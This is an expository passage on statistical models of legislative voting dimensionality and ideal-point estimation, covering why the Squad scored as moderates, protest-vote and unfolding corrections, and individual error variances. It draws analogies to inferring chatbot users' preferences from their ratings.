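Another approach is to hide some of the data, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts what was hidden. Extra dimensions that only fit noise should not improve these predictions. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient adaptive dimension selection algorithm for multidimensional probit graded response models*, tested this on simulated questionnaires with three true dimensions. They divided the respondents into five groups and hid each group in turn. The model that predicted best tended to have too many dimensions, as did the model with the lowest DIC. BIC tended to choose too few when there were few respondents. Taking the smallest model within one standard error of the best helped, but the result still varied with the number of respondents and questions.

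Held-out prediction also has a limitation that more data won't fix. The hidden answers usually concern the same kinds of question as the visible ones, so a dimension that rarely comes up improves prediction very little, even if it is real.

Zhou and colleagues proposed a prior that lets the analyst estimate the number of dimensions while fitting a single model. The analyst starts with more dimensions than could plausibly be needed to fit the data. For each dimension, the prior either allows large discriminations or shrinks them to almost zero, which switches the dimension off. Later dimensions are more likely to start switched off, and they stay on only if there is a clear pattern in the answers. The estimate is the most common number of dimensions left on during the computation.

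The method was tried on 3,000 people who had answered all 300 items of a personality questionnaire. Starting from an upper limit of ten dimensions, it settled on five in 24 of 25 runs and on three in the other. All the runs used the same answers, so their agreement shows that the computation is stable, but the runs don't count as separate confirmations. The questionnaire was designed to measure five traits, with 60 items for each, so the method recovered a structure that the designers had built in. It could not have found a trait that none of the items measured.

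With less data, the prior switches off real dimensions. In simulations with four true dimensions, the model found all four only 16 per cent of the time with 200 respondents and 40 items, compared with 96 per cent of the time with 1,000 respondents and 100 items. A personalised AI system may have many users, but each answers few questions.

### Two parties and fifteen issues

All these tools measure how many dimensions it takes to describe the votes. Aldrich and colleagues argue that legislators' preferences can have many more dimensions than that, because a gap between two parties can hide the additional ones.

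Suppose, for example, that legislators' positions on taxes and farming are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. A bill involves both issues equally, so a legislator votes yea when the two positions add up to more than zero. If there are no parties, someone who knows only the legislators' positions on taxes will correctly predict 75 per cent of the votes. Now suppose there are two equal parties whose average positions on taxes are −3 and +3, with the same spread as before within each party and no difference between them on farming. Positions on taxes alone will then predict about 98 per cent of the votes. Farming is still as important to the bill, and legislators still disagree about it as much, but it rarely changes a vote.

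Aldrich and colleagues ran 3,600 simulations of this kind. Each had 101 legislators in two parties, between 1 and 20 true dimensions, and a gap between the parties on up to four of them. The legislators voted on randomly placed proposals, and NOMINATE scaled 525 of the votes. When the parties did not differ, a single dimension fitted the votes as well as it does in the real Senate only if there were between one and three true dimensions. With a gap of three standard deviations, the fit resembled the real Senate's whether there were one, seven or fifteen. By their comparison, even the Senate of 1959–61, perhaps the least polarised since the war, had a gap of three or four standard deviations. The effect was weaker in some simulations where the parties differed on only one dimension, presumably because the other issues can affect votes more when only one of many divides the parties.

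This weakens both of Poole and Rosenthal's replies to Koford. Their benchmark of 69.4 per cent assumed that legislators were evenly spread, with no gap in the middle. The correlations between policy areas covered the whole House, so any gap between the parties that appeared in several areas would have raised those correlations.

In the simulations, scaling each party separately removed most of the distortion. Aldrich and colleagues then scaled the parties separately in the real Senate from 1945 to 2010. The fit of one dimension had improved greatly since the 1960s for the chamber as a whole, but had barely changed within the parties. This suggests that the parties moved apart and that senators' preferences did not become simpler. Analysing the parties separately means discarding votes on which a party was united, but this doesn't explain the contrast, because scaling the whole chamber on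 the remaining votes gave nearly the same results as before.

The Senate comparison is less conclusive than the simulations and, as the paper acknowledges, isn't a formal test. One difficulty is that the simulated parties always had the same internal spread. If real parties have become more uniform on the main dimension, the remaining differences within each party may be mostly noise, and one dimension would then fit badly even if there were no others. The simulations do show that a good one-dimensional fit in a polarised legislature is weak evidence of one-dimensional preferences.

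Heckman and Snyder (1997), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, had already used voting data to argue that Congress needs more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal allowed. They found that issue-specific attributes had an important effect on votes. They also found too many dimensions for the median voter model to describe Congress, since that model assumes the legislator in the middle of a line decides the outcome, and with several dimensions there is usually no such legislator. Their method assumes that the probability of a yea vote rises linearly with position, whereas NOMINATE and the Φ model use an S-shaped curve, so some of their extra dimensions may be compensating for curvature that a linear model can't represent. Their conclusion is still consistent with the finding in *Polarization and Ideology* that a single dimension can predict most votes while leaving out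 things that legislators care about.

### Which votes get taken

Legislators can reveal a preference on an issue only if it comes to a vote. Party leaders and committees influence which bills reach the floor. If they hold back bills that would split their own party, the dimension behind the split may never appear in the data.

Poole and Rosenthal tested whether the agenda explained their result. They used two lists of topics to measure how varied each House's votes were, and compared this with how much the second dimension improved the fit. The correlations were close to zero (−0.09 and −0.16), so they concluded that a narrow agenda did not explain Congress's low dimensionality. But the lists left out bills that never reached the floor, and did not distinguish a farm bill that divided the parties from one that divided farming states from the rest.

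*The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that the single dimension found in whole Congresses often disappears within individual bills, and that several dimensions are the norm for most major bills and policy areas. The model in *Multiple Ideal Points*, by Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland, lets each legislator have different ideal points in different policy areas and estimates which legislators need only one. A single line may fit some legislators but not others, and one estimate for the whole chamber can't show this difference.

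The order of votes also contains information, because the alternative to a bill is usually whatever passed last. In *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model*, Clinton and Meirowitz (2001) point out that standard methods ignore this, and they use an example with three legislators to show how ignoring it can hide a dimension. Legislator 1 votes for proposals A, B and C, legislator 2 for A and C, and legislator 3 only for C. With the legislators on a line in the order 1, 2, 3, a single cutpoint explains each vote.

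The order of the votes rules this line out. A passes by two votes to one, so the vote on B is between B and A. B fails, so the vote on C is between C and A. Legislator 1 prefers B to A, legislator 3 prefers the original policy to A, and legislator 2 prefers A to both. On a line, this is possible only if A lies between legislators 1 and 3. Moving policy away from A in either direction would then take it farther from one of them, yet all three vote to move to C. At least two dimensions are needed, but a method that ignores the order of the votes finds only one.

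### Which prompts and which answers

The same formula applies to choices between chatbot answers, so the dimensions a developer recovers should depend on which prompts and answer pairs people saw. This is an inference from the algebra and the evidence from Congress, and it still needs testing on users.

Suppose that in every pair shown to users, the more hedged answer is also longer by the same amount. The discriminations for hedging and length are then always equal, so β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ becomes β₁(x₁ + x₂), and only the sum of a user's two coordinates affects their choices. A user at (2, 0), who wants a lot of hedging at ordinary length, is as likely to make each choice as a user at (0, 2), who wants long answers with ordinary hedging. Every method in this section would find one dimension, and testing on held-out pairs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. It would show only if the two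 users compared a short, hedged answer with a long, blunt one and chose differently.

Rare topics have a similar problem. If 1 per cent of the comparisons involve medical advice, and a dimension for medical caution would raise accuracy on them from 50 to 90 per cent, overall accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. That is less than the one-point gain that Poole and Rosenthal thought too small to justify a third dimension for the Senate. But for someone who mostly asks about their health, this dimension would matter more than any other.

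Developers have more control over the comparisons than political scientists have over the agenda of Congress, so they can choose pairs in which length and hedging vary separately, and collect enough comparisons on uncommon topics to estimate a dimension for them. If users fall into two camps on one subject, developers can fit the model within each camp, as Aldrich and colleagues did with the parties, and see whether its users still differ in ways that the main dimension misses.

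## The Squad: why some of the most left-wing members score as moderates

In January 2019 four new Democrats entered the US House and soon became known as the Squad: Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib. Few observers doubted that they belonged to the left wing of their party. Ocasio-Cortez supported reparations for slavery and wanted to abolish the immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Yet NOMINATE placed her to the right of most of the new Democrats, and within months it placed the other three near her. Such an error is usually hard to prove because nobody can observe an ideal point directly. Here the members' public positions were strong evidence of one, and political scientists could trace it to a small number of votes.

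### Thirteen nay votes

Lewis explains this in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, first published in 2019, and in a Voteview post from a month earlier about Ocasio-Cortez alone. At the time of the earlier post, NOMINATE still ranked Omar, Tlaib and Lauren Underwood as the three most liberal new Democrats. The House then held votes on money for the crisis at the southern border. In the most important of these, Roll Call 413 on an emergency spending bill, Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley and Tlaib were the only Democrats to vote nay, along with all but three Republicans. The estimated positions of Omar, Pressley and Tlaib moved towards Ocasio-Cortez's, while that of Underwood, who had voted yea, stayed the same.

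Voteview recalculates the figures on the page, and they now run to the end of the 116th Congress (2019–21). The page lists 13 votes on which all four voted nay, although NOMINATE put their chance of doing so below 40 per cent on average. Underwood voted yea on all 13.

A few votes could move the four so far because almost nobody in their party joined them. When many left-wing members vote with the Republicans, the vote no longer separates left from right, so its estimated discrimination falls and it has little effect on anyone's position. When only a handful defect, the vote keeps its high discrimination and the defectors look like conservatives. For the same reason, NOMINATE correctly identifies Susan Collins, a Republican senator who often breaks with her party, as a moderate.

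The members' many votes with their party did little to move their estimated positions back to the left, because few roll calls divided the Democratic left from the centre. A moderate and a left-winger would have voted alike on most of them. The earlier Voteview post reports that the fit to Ocasio-Cortez's votes worsened quickly if her estimated position moved right, but only slowly if it moved left. Lewis expected the four to drift left as the House took more votes that divided the party. The current table still ranks them 17th, 29th, 33rd and 34th among 58 new Democrats, with Underwood third.

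### How one vote outweighs twenty

A small calculation reproduces the effect. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, write the standard model as

P(yea) = Λ(β(x − α))

where Λ is the logistic function and α is now the cutpoint itself. Suppose a Democrat votes yea on 20 bills with a cutpoint of 0, then nay on one bill with a cutpoint of 1. All 21 bills have β = −3, with the minus sign meaning that support comes from the left. The probability of this voting record at position x is

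Λ(−3x)²⁰ × [1 − Λ(−3(x − 1))]

The 20 yeas alone fit better the farther left x goes, without limit, while the nay fits better the farther right it goes. Each vote pulls on x with a strength of 3 (the size of β) times the probability the model gave to the choice the member did not make. At x = −0.98, the model gives each yea a probability of 95 per cent, so each pulls left with a strength of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, and the 20 together pull with a strength of 3. The model gives the nay a probability of only 0.3 per cent, so it pulls right with a strength of almost 3. The two sides balance, so −0.98 is the best-fitting position.

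The calculation doesn't use the member's true position, so someone at −2 gets the same estimate as someone at −5 if they cast the same votes. Additional loyal votes would correct the estimate only slowly, because each one is so predictable. With 200 yeas instead of 20, the single nay would still keep the estimate at −1.76.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the member casts the last vote in protest, whatever their position. The probability of the nay becomes

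0.05 + 0.95 × [1 − Λ(−3(x − 1))]

At −0.98, the probability of a nay is now 5.2 per cent instead of 0.3. A nay is still unusual, but moving the member to the right hardly makes it more likely, so its pull falls from 3 to 0.14. The yeas now outweigh it at every position. In this example, any protest probability above about 0.25 per cent is enough to produce this result.

| Votes included | Best fit to the votes alone | Best fit if positions follow a standard bell curve |
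|---|---|---|
| 20 yeas | As far left as the scale allows | −1.28 |
| 20 yeas and one nay | −0.98 | −0.89 |
| 20 yeas and one nay, with a 5% chance of protest | As far left as the scale allows | −1.26 |

### Opposition from both ends

Ends-against-the-middle voting occurs when people at both ends of a scale oppose something that the middle supports. It is easiest to document at the Supreme Court because justices publish their reasons. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne* (2015), a centrist majority struck down a Maryland tax scheme because it discriminated against interstate trade. The conservatives Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they rejected the constitutional doctrine behind the ruling. The liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Elena Kagan, also dissented, but she accepted the doctrine and thought it permitted the tax. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery show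 that the standard model fits an almost flat line to this case, as if the votes had nothing to do with ideology.

The House had a similar vote in early 2019 on a bill to avert a government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it did not fund a border wall, while left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut spending on border detention enough.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery handle such votes with an unfolding model. They imagine four responses to a bill, running from left to right: nay from the left, yea from the left, yea from the right and nay from the right. They calculate a probability for each, then add up the two kinds of yea and the two kinds of nay, since the record doesn't distinguish them. For a vote with only two options, their formula simplifies to

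P(yea) = 1 / (1 + c(e^(a(x − δ)) + e^(−a(x − δ)) − 1))

Here δ is the position where support peaks, a is the discrimination, and a smaller c means broader support. With δ = −0.5, a = 3 and c = 0.05, the probability of a yea vote is 95 per cent for a member at −0.5 and 5 per cent for a member at either −2.5 or 1.5. A nay is therefore evidence that the member is at one end or the other, and the member's other votes indicate which.

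The model has one more parameter per vote than the standard one. If δ lies beyond all the members on one side, support rises or falls from one end of the chamber to the other, as in the standard model. The extra flexibility did no harm when Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes from the standard model, since the two methods' estimates of the members' positions had a correlation of 0.999.

Allowing a nay to come from either side makes estimation harder. Two quite different positions may fit a member's votes well, and a computation that starts near the wrong one may stay there. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery therefore run six computations in parallel. Five of them accept poorly fitting positions more readily, so they can move between those that fit well. They occasionally swap positions with the sixth, which is the only one used for the results.

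The analysis covered 438 members and 846 roll calls from the 116th House. The standard item response model scored the four Squad members as moderates, while the unfolding model scored them as the most liberal members of the House. The models disagreed next most about Pramila Jayapal, Peter DeFazio and Ro Khanna, all from the party's progressive wing, whom the unfolding model also placed far to the left. On nearly 17 per cent of the roll calls, the modelled probability of a yes vote both rose and fell across the left-right scale. Across both chambers from the 110th to the 116th Congress, the share of such roll calls ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

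One limitation is that the probability of a yea still depends only on the member's position and the bill. This matters for the vote on the House's rules at the start of the 116th Congress. Lei and Rodriguez, whose unfolding model gives each roll call two nay positions, report that only three Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna, joined most Republicans in voting against the rules. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* criticises that earlier model for predicting too little support among the most left-wing Democrats, given how few of them voted nay. Any model based on position alone has some difficulty here, since it has to give similar predictions for left-wing members who rebelled and those who did not.

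### A separate probability of protest

Fowler and Lewis give each member of the majority party a personal probability of protest, ρ. A protest, in their definition, is a nay from a member who prefers the bill to the status quo. It is possible only when at least 90 per cent of the member's party votes yea, and the model is then

P(yea) = (1 − ρ) × Λ(β(x − α))

P(nay) = ρ + (1 − ρ) × [1 − Λ(β(x − α))]

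All other votes follow the standard model. The model allows protest votes only in the majority party because that party controls the agenda. The minority rarely gets its own bills to the floor, so its members have few chances to vote against their leaders' proposals. Fowler and Lewis admit that the 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but thresholds from 70 to 95 per cent led to much the same conclusions. Allowing protests in the minority party also made almost no difference in the Congress where they tested it.

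Nobody knows which nays are protests, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates this by alternating between two steps. The first step calculates the probability that each eligible nay was a protest, using the current estimates. The second fits the standard model again, weighting each vote by the probability that it was *not* a protest, and sets each member's ρ to the average protest probability over the votes where a protest was possible. The steps repeat until the estimates settle.

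In the worked example, the member starts at −0.98, where a nay on ideological grounds has a probability of 0.26 per cent. With ρ at 0.05, the probability that the nay was a protest is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0026) = 0.95

The nay therefore counts as only a twentieth of a vote in the next fit, which puts the member at −2.02. An ideological nay is even less plausible at that position, so the vote's weight falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the following fit gives −3.03. For a real member, votes that divide the left wing would stop this drift.

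The method does not treat every defection as a protest. Jared Golden was the only Democrat to vote against a bill to extend background checks on gun purchases. His other votes were conservative for a Democrat, so the model attributes this one to his ideological position and still ranks him as the party's most moderate member. It can also distinguish Ocasio-Cortez from Barbara Lee, who has a similarly liberal record but cast few protest votes. An unfolding model can't distinguish them because it has no parameter for a member's willingness to rebel.

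By the 117th Congress (2021–23), the Squad had six members. The standard item response model ranked them between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. When the model included the protest term, they were six of the seven most liberal members. Jesús "Chuy" García, a Democrat outside the group, ranked sixth. Most other members' positions hardly changed.

### How much the correction proves

Since Fowler and Lewis developed their model partly to explain the Squad's scores, its success with the Squad is weak evidence that it works in general. A better test is to compare its scores with information the model did not use. Fowler and Lewis used campaign-finance scores, which place candidates according to who donates to them. In 20 of 21 Congresses, the protest-adjusted scores for majority-party members correlated more strongly with the campaign-finance scores than the standard scores did. Duck-Mayr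 and Montgomery's scores also beat the standard ones in seven of ten Congresses, and the protest-adjusted scores beat theirs in seven of the same ten.

The consistency is impressive, but donations are a questionable benchmark. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.017 between campaign-finance scores and NOMINATE among Democrats. Donations may reveal little about where Democrats stand relative to each other, or errors in NOMINATE may hide the connection, as Fowler and Lewis suspect. The errors they correct explain at most part of the weak correlation, since the adjusted and standard scores are nearly identical in most Congresses.

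Protests are also rare. In data from 1889 to 2022, they were possible on 27.4 per cent of bills, and the model estimates an average of three protest votes on those bills. That is fewer than one in 500 of all votes. Only two bills would have had a different outcome without them.

The number of protest votes is a poor guide to how much they distort the scores. Protests were most common between 1933 and 1944, and the Congresses with the Squad in the majority had fewer than usual. Yet the adjusted and standard scores for the majority party differ more in the 115th to 117th Congresses than in any others except the 58th (1903–04). Protests now come disproportionately from members at the ends of the scale, whose positions they distort most.

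The 58th Congress is harder to interpret. The protest term moves Edward Vreeland, a Republican from New York, from 95th to second most conservative member. Fowler and Lewis suggest that he and several others were protesting against Joseph Cannon, the new Speaker, who had taken unusual powers. Some of the group criticised Cannon openly, but Vreeland later became his ally. The Squad's speeches and policy positions support the correction to their scores, but there is much less evidence to check Vreeland's against.

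Average accuracy would never have revealed the problem, because explaining one vote in 500 perfectly improves classification by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In the 1990s, Poole and Rosenthal tried a model with two cutpoints per vote, which let members at both ends vote together against the middle. It hardly reduced the classification error, so keeping the simpler model was reasonable by that standard.

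Fowler and Lewis say that the correction makes only a modest difference in most applications. For instance, it increases the estimated polarisation of Congress and strengthens the estimated link between a district's politics and its representative's position, but both findings were already established. The correction matters far more for estimating where a particular member stands.

### Is protest a second dimension?

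One objection is that a second dimension could explain these votes without a special term for protest. A member might like a bill on the left-right dimension but dislike it on another, such as trust in the party's leaders. Fowler and Lewis accept that this is possible in principle. Their own model could be described as two-dimensional, with a second dimension that is limited to capturing protests.

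In reply, they fitted ordinary models with more and more dimensions, and the members' scores on the first dimension did not move towards the protest-adjusted scores. No weighted sum of the dimensions reproduced the adjusted scores either. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) likewise warn that adding dimensions to a monotone model often fails to correct the poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret.

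Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested the reverse possibility, that their unfolding model would mistake a real second dimension for ends-against-the-middle voting. They simulated 100 members voting on 400 bills in two dimensions, and the model recovered the first dimension with a correlation above 0.99. They concede that it could fail if the second dimension were related to extremity on the first, for example if party loyalty declined towards the ends of the scale. This is a concern because that example is close to a description of the Squad.

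Given these tests, another dimension of the usual kind is unlikely to place the Squad correctly, but the tests can't show why the members voted nay. A member might be punishing the leadership, appealing to activists or holding out for a better bill, and any of these would produce the same voting record. Fowler and Lewis take no strong position on the motive, and they don't need one to correct the scores. The motive would matter for predicting future votes, because a member who is holding out should vote yea once the bill goes far enough.

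### People and bills on one map

A third approach changes what the model measures distance to. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, give each bill a single position among the members, like the model of the Korean Assembly. The log-odds of a yea are

t + b − γd

where t is the member's general tendency to vote yea, b is the bill's general popularity, d is the straight-line distance between member and bill, and γ determines how much distance matters. The standard model compares distances to two policies, and part of each cancels. Here there is only one distance, so members on opposite sides of a bill can both be too far away to support it.

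Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to find factions. They object to the standard model's squared distances because they don't add up as distances on a map should. For points at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from the first to the last is 4, but the squared distances of the two steps between them add up to 2. With ordinary distance, a researcher can meaningfully ask whether one faction is twice as far from the party's centre as another.

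In one simulation, two large party blocs opposed bills that a small faction from each party supported. The new model placed the two small factions closer together, with the bills between them. The standard model stretched all the members along a second axis, which obscured the alliance.

Lee and colleagues then mapped 451 members and 1,225 roll calls from the 118th House (2023–25) in two dimensions. Resolutions to withdraw troops from Syria and Somalia appeared between the Squad and the Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans, because support came mainly from these two factions. They interpret the second dimension as a division between outsiders and the party establishments. This dimension is informative about alliances, but it also moves the far left and the far right closer together, so distance on the map no longer measures left-right disagreement alone.

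The application does not show that the model corrects the Squad's scores, because the standard model already put the Squad at the left end in the 118th House. The protest explanation predicts this placement, because Democrats had few bills from their own leaders to protest against after Republicans won the majority.

The new distance model is worse than the standard one at predicting votes it hasn't seen. Both models correctly classified about 94 per cent of the votes used to fit them. Lee and colleagues also hid a fifth of the votes and measured the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual votes. This error was 0.075 for the distance model and 0.046 for the standard one. They call their model competitive, but its error is more than 60 per cent larger, a substantial loss of accuracy in exchange for a clearer map.

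### Evidence from outside the roll calls

All three remedies use the same votes but change the assumptions about what a nay means. Meisels and colleagues add other evidence instead. They start from existing scores for House candidates based on roll calls, campaign donations and the text of policy pages on campaign websites. Within each source, they calculate the distance between every pair of candidates. They then look for one set of positions whose distances match those in all the sources as closely as possible, after adjusting for each source's scale. If a candidate has no score in one source, the calculation skips that candidate's pairs in that source.

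The result covers 5,389 candidacies from 2016 to 2024, including people who never won a seat and so never cast a roll-call vote. Campaign websites are useful for a case like the Squad's because candidates choose what to write about and how strong a position to take, whereas in a roll call they can only accept or reject the bill in front of them.

Outside evidence also helps researchers avoid circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher asks whether moderates vote against their party more often. NOMINATE gives members moderate scores partly because they vote against their party, so some connection is guaranteed. Meisels and colleagues found that the connection was stronger with NOMINATE than with the consensus scores, by about 8 per cent among Democrats and 29 per cent among Republicans.

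The consensus estimate reduces NOMINATE's error in placing a member but does not remove it, because NOMINATE is one of the inputs. Among Democrats, the sources also agree so little that it is unclear how much consensus there is. The campaign-finance scores correlate with the combined positions at just under 0.2.

Meisels and colleagues split each source's scores into a part that the consensus explains and a remainder. The remainder is a by-product of the method, but it may be more useful for finding misplaced people. A large positive remainder for NOMINATE means that a member's votes look more conservative than the rest of the evidence, as one would expect for a left-wing protester. An analyst could use it to decide whose records to read more closely.

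### Rejecting an answer that doesn't go far enough

A chatbot user can create the same ambiguity with a thumbs-down. Suppose Ruth's ideal point is at 2, among heavily hedged answers, and she has chosen the more hedged of two answers 20 times. She then gives a thumbs-down to a moderately hedged answer because it still leaves out a warning she wanted. If the system treats this as a vote against hedging, her record can be the mirror image of the Democrat's in the worked example. With the cutpoints at 0 and −1 and β = 3, her estimated ideal point is 0.98, and it would be the same if her true ideal point were at 5.

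This is an inference from the algebra, since the studies of the Squad contain no chatbot users. The error could be worse in a personalised system because a user's estimated position affects the answers they receive, whereas NOMINATE's scores do not change the bills that Congress votes on. Ruth would get less hedging than she wants and might reject more answers for the same reason. Each rejection would then push the estimate farther from her real position.

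The political remedies would need some changes to work for individual users. An unfolding model suits ratings of single answers well, as long as the system has enough ratings to tell which end of the scale a user is at. A protest probability for each user would be harder to estimate. The House analysis had hundreds of votes per member, and its 90 per cent rule used party membership to identify possible protest votes. Most users supply far fewer ratings and have no equivalent of party membership. A developer could look for answers that nearly all similar users liked, but would first have to know which users are similar to Ruth, and that is uncertain.

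Unlike the researchers who studied old roll calls, developers can ask a user who gives a thumbs-down whether the answer hedged too much or too little. One reply would show which complaint the rating reflects, and the system could store it with the rating so that a later model would not have to infer the reason.

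## Feingold and McCain: legislators whom the main dimension predicts badly

The Squad's protests were rare and concerned bills that nearly everyone else in their party supported, so researchers could treat them as a special kind of vote. Some legislators break with their party more often, on many subjects and for reasons that few colleagues share. Russ Feingold, a Democrat from Wisconsin, was the only senator to vote against the Patriot Act in 2001. John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, worked with him on a campaign-finance law that most Republican senators opposed. The standard model assumes that position predicts everyone's votes equally well, so it can account for a senator's unexpected votes only by moving that senator along the line.

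Lauderdale's *Unpredictable Voters in Ideal Point Estimation* (2010) dropped this assumption. Its model gives each legislator a second number, an error variance, which measures how poorly the shared dimensions predict that legislator's votes.

### A position and a spread

In the standard model, the errors on a given vote have the same spread for every legislator. Lauderdale's model multiplies that spread by a personal factor s, so the formula becomes

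P(yea) = Φ((βx − α)/s)

The individual error variance is s². If s is 1, the model is the standard one. If s is large, the number inside Φ shrinks towards zero and the predicted probability of each vote approaches one half. Doubling every s, β and α leaves the predictions unchanged, so the modeler also has to fix the typical size of s.

Two hypothetical senators illustrate how s affects an estimated position. One is steady, at −1 with s = 1, and the other is erratic, at −2 with s = 4. Each votes on equal numbers of bills with cutpoints at −1, 0 and 1, and every bill's discrimination has an absolute value of 2. The table shows how often each senator takes the liberal side.

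| | Cutpoint −1 | Cutpoint 0 | Cutpoint 1 | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady senator at −1 | 50% | 98% | over 99% | 83% |
| Erratic senator at −2 | 69% | 84% | 93% | 82% |

The totals are almost the same. If we fit the standard model to the erratic senator's votes, taking the cutpoints as known, the best position is −0.84, slightly to the right of the steady senator. The unexpected conservative votes pull the estimate to the right, as the Squad's nays did.

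Lauderdale's model can also use the differences between columns. The erratic senator's percentages are Φ(0.5), Φ(1) and Φ(1.5), so the input to Φ rises by 0.5 for each unit of cutpoint. It would rise by 2 if s were 1, so s must be 4. At the same rate, the input reaches zero at a cutpoint of −2, where the senator is equally likely to vote either way, so −2 is the true ideal point.

If Feingold's and McCain's votes depart from the main dimension as the erratic senator's do, the standard model will place Feingold too far to the right and McCain too far to the left.

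Its intervals for them will also be too narrow, because each vote by an unpredictable senator contains less information about position. When a bill's cutpoint is at the senator's position, this information falls with the square of s, so 16 votes by the erratic senator provide as much information as one by the steady senator.

### Why another dimension doesn't help

A second dimension could help explain Feingold's votes if many legislators shared the influence behind them, as they did with civil rights. When an influence, such as an unusual principle or an industry found in a single state, affects only one senator, everyone else has a coordinate of zero on the new dimension. Each bill's discrimination on that dimension then affects only that senator's vote, so the model has to estimate it from a single yea or nay. It can fit all the senator's past votes perfectly and still be no better at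 predicting the next one. Estimates are little better if three or four senators share the influence, because each discrimination still depends on only three or four votes.

An individual error variance adds only one number for each senator. It can represent how often Feingold departs from the main dimension's predictions, though it can't predict in which direction.

A legislator who voted consistently on an issue that the model left out could have the same large variance as one who voted carelessly, so a large variance does not mean that someone votes at random. Lauderdale also used the variances to look for dimensions missing from the model and for ideal points that had changed over time, in data from the US Congress, the European Parliament and the UN General Assembly.

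*B-Call* (2025) separates position from spread more directly. It scores each of a legislator's votes, then uses the average score as the legislator's position and the standard deviation as a measure of what the paper calls cohesion. Two deputies from the same party in the Chilean Congress had similar averages, but one deputy's scores varied much more from vote to vote.

### Thirty votes or three hundred

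Lauderdale tested his model on simulated legislatures, where he knew the true values, and it recovered the legislators' relative positions better than the standard model did. But estimating one person's error variance takes many votes, as the two senators in the table illustrate.

In ten votes spread over the three groups, both the steady and the erratic senator take the conservative side about twice. They differ in which bills they do it on, but two votes are too few to show a pattern. Suppose the erratic senator votes equally often in each group and we know the cutpoints. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent interval for that senator's s runs from about 1, the steady senator's value, to 16 after 30 votes, and from about 2.6 to 6.2 after 300. The several hundred votes a senator casts in a Congress should be enough to separate the steadiest members from the most erratic, but not to rank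 everyone in between.

### Ron Paul and 74 issues

If a legislator's departures follow a pattern by subject, a model that knows what each bill is about can do more than measure their frequency. Ron Paul, a Republican representative from Texas, consistently opposed US involvement in foreign military operations, unlike most of his party. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, let a legislator's position shift with the subject of the bill:

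P(yea) = Λ((x + z₁θ₁ + … + z₇₄θ₇₄)a + b)

Here θ₁ to θ₇₄ are the shares of the bill's text that concern each of 74 issues, and z₁ to z₇₄ are the legislator's adjustments on those issues. The bill's discrimination is a, and its general popularity is b. On a bill entirely about finance, the legislator votes as if their position were x plus the finance adjustment. Gerrish and Blei estimated the shares from the words of the bills and from subject labels that the Congressional Research Service assigns. They also used a prior that keeps most adjustments near zero, because they expected each legislator to depart from the main dimension on only a few issues.

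They fitted the model to about 1.2 million votes from 1999 to 2010. In the House of 2009–10, the ordinary model correctly classified 98 per cent of the votes used to fit it, but far fewer of Paul's. The paper gives his figure as both 80.0 and 83.8 per cent, and reports that the adjustments raised the higher figure to 87.9 per cent. The adjustments placed him as more conservative than expected on health, human rights and international affairs, and more liberal on racial and ethnic relations.

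The issue-adjusted model can also account for a vote on which many members departed from their usual positions. On a resolution recognising AmeriCorps, a community service programme, it misclassified one of 408 votes, compared with 31 for the ordinary model.

On votes hidden from the model, the improvement was much smaller. The largest gain was in the House of 2001–02, where the geometric mean probability rose from about 85.7 to 86.0 per cent. To check that the gain came from the issues, Gerrish and Blei shuffled the issue shares among the bills and fitted the model again. The shuffled versions always predicted worse, so knowing a bill's subject does help predict votes. However, the model's fit improved most on procedural matters, such as votes to adjourn, on which the parties divide more sharply than usual, so some of the improvement reflects party discipline rather than individual views.

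The adjustments for a single person need more caution. Gerrish and Blei counted an adjustment as significant if it was larger than in all of 20 shuffled versions. An adjustment with no real basis has about a 1 in 21 chance of passing this test, so a legislator with no unusual views would have significant adjustments on three or four of the 74 issues on average. *How They Vote*, a shorter paper on the same model, lists ten issues for Paul. Some of these are almost certainly real departures, but a few could be due to chance.

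Later models use the subject of a bill in other ways. Shin (2024), in *Measuring Issue Specific Ideal Points from Roll Call Votes*, argues that analysing each issue separately discards information and makes positions hard to compare across issues, so his model uses all the votes together to estimate an axis for each issue. In their study of the Korean Assembly, Lee and colleagues first mapped legislators and bills, then estimated how each legislator's closeness to a bill depended on its topics. They also gave each legislator a precision, which is higher when the topics explain that closeness well. This combines issue adjustments with a measure of individual spread, although the precision describes distances on the fitted map, not errors in the votes.

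All these methods require a person to have voted several times on an issue. They also can't explain a departure unrelated to the bill's subject.

### Exceptions one vote at a time

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, allow an exception for any single vote. They add a shift γ for each combination of legislator and bill:

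P(yea) = Φ(βx − α + γ)

If every γ could take any value, the model could explain every vote perfectly and the positions would mean nothing. Seo and colleagues therefore penalize every nonzero γ by the same amount, whatever its size, using the ℓ0 penalty in the title.

At the recommended setting, each exception carries a penalty of 4.5 on the log-likelihood scale. A large enough shift can make any vote almost certain, so an exception improves the log-likelihood by more than the penalty when the rest of the model gives the vote a probability below e^(−4.5), or about 1.1 per cent. The model then treats the vote as an exception, and the vote has almost no effect on the legislator's position.

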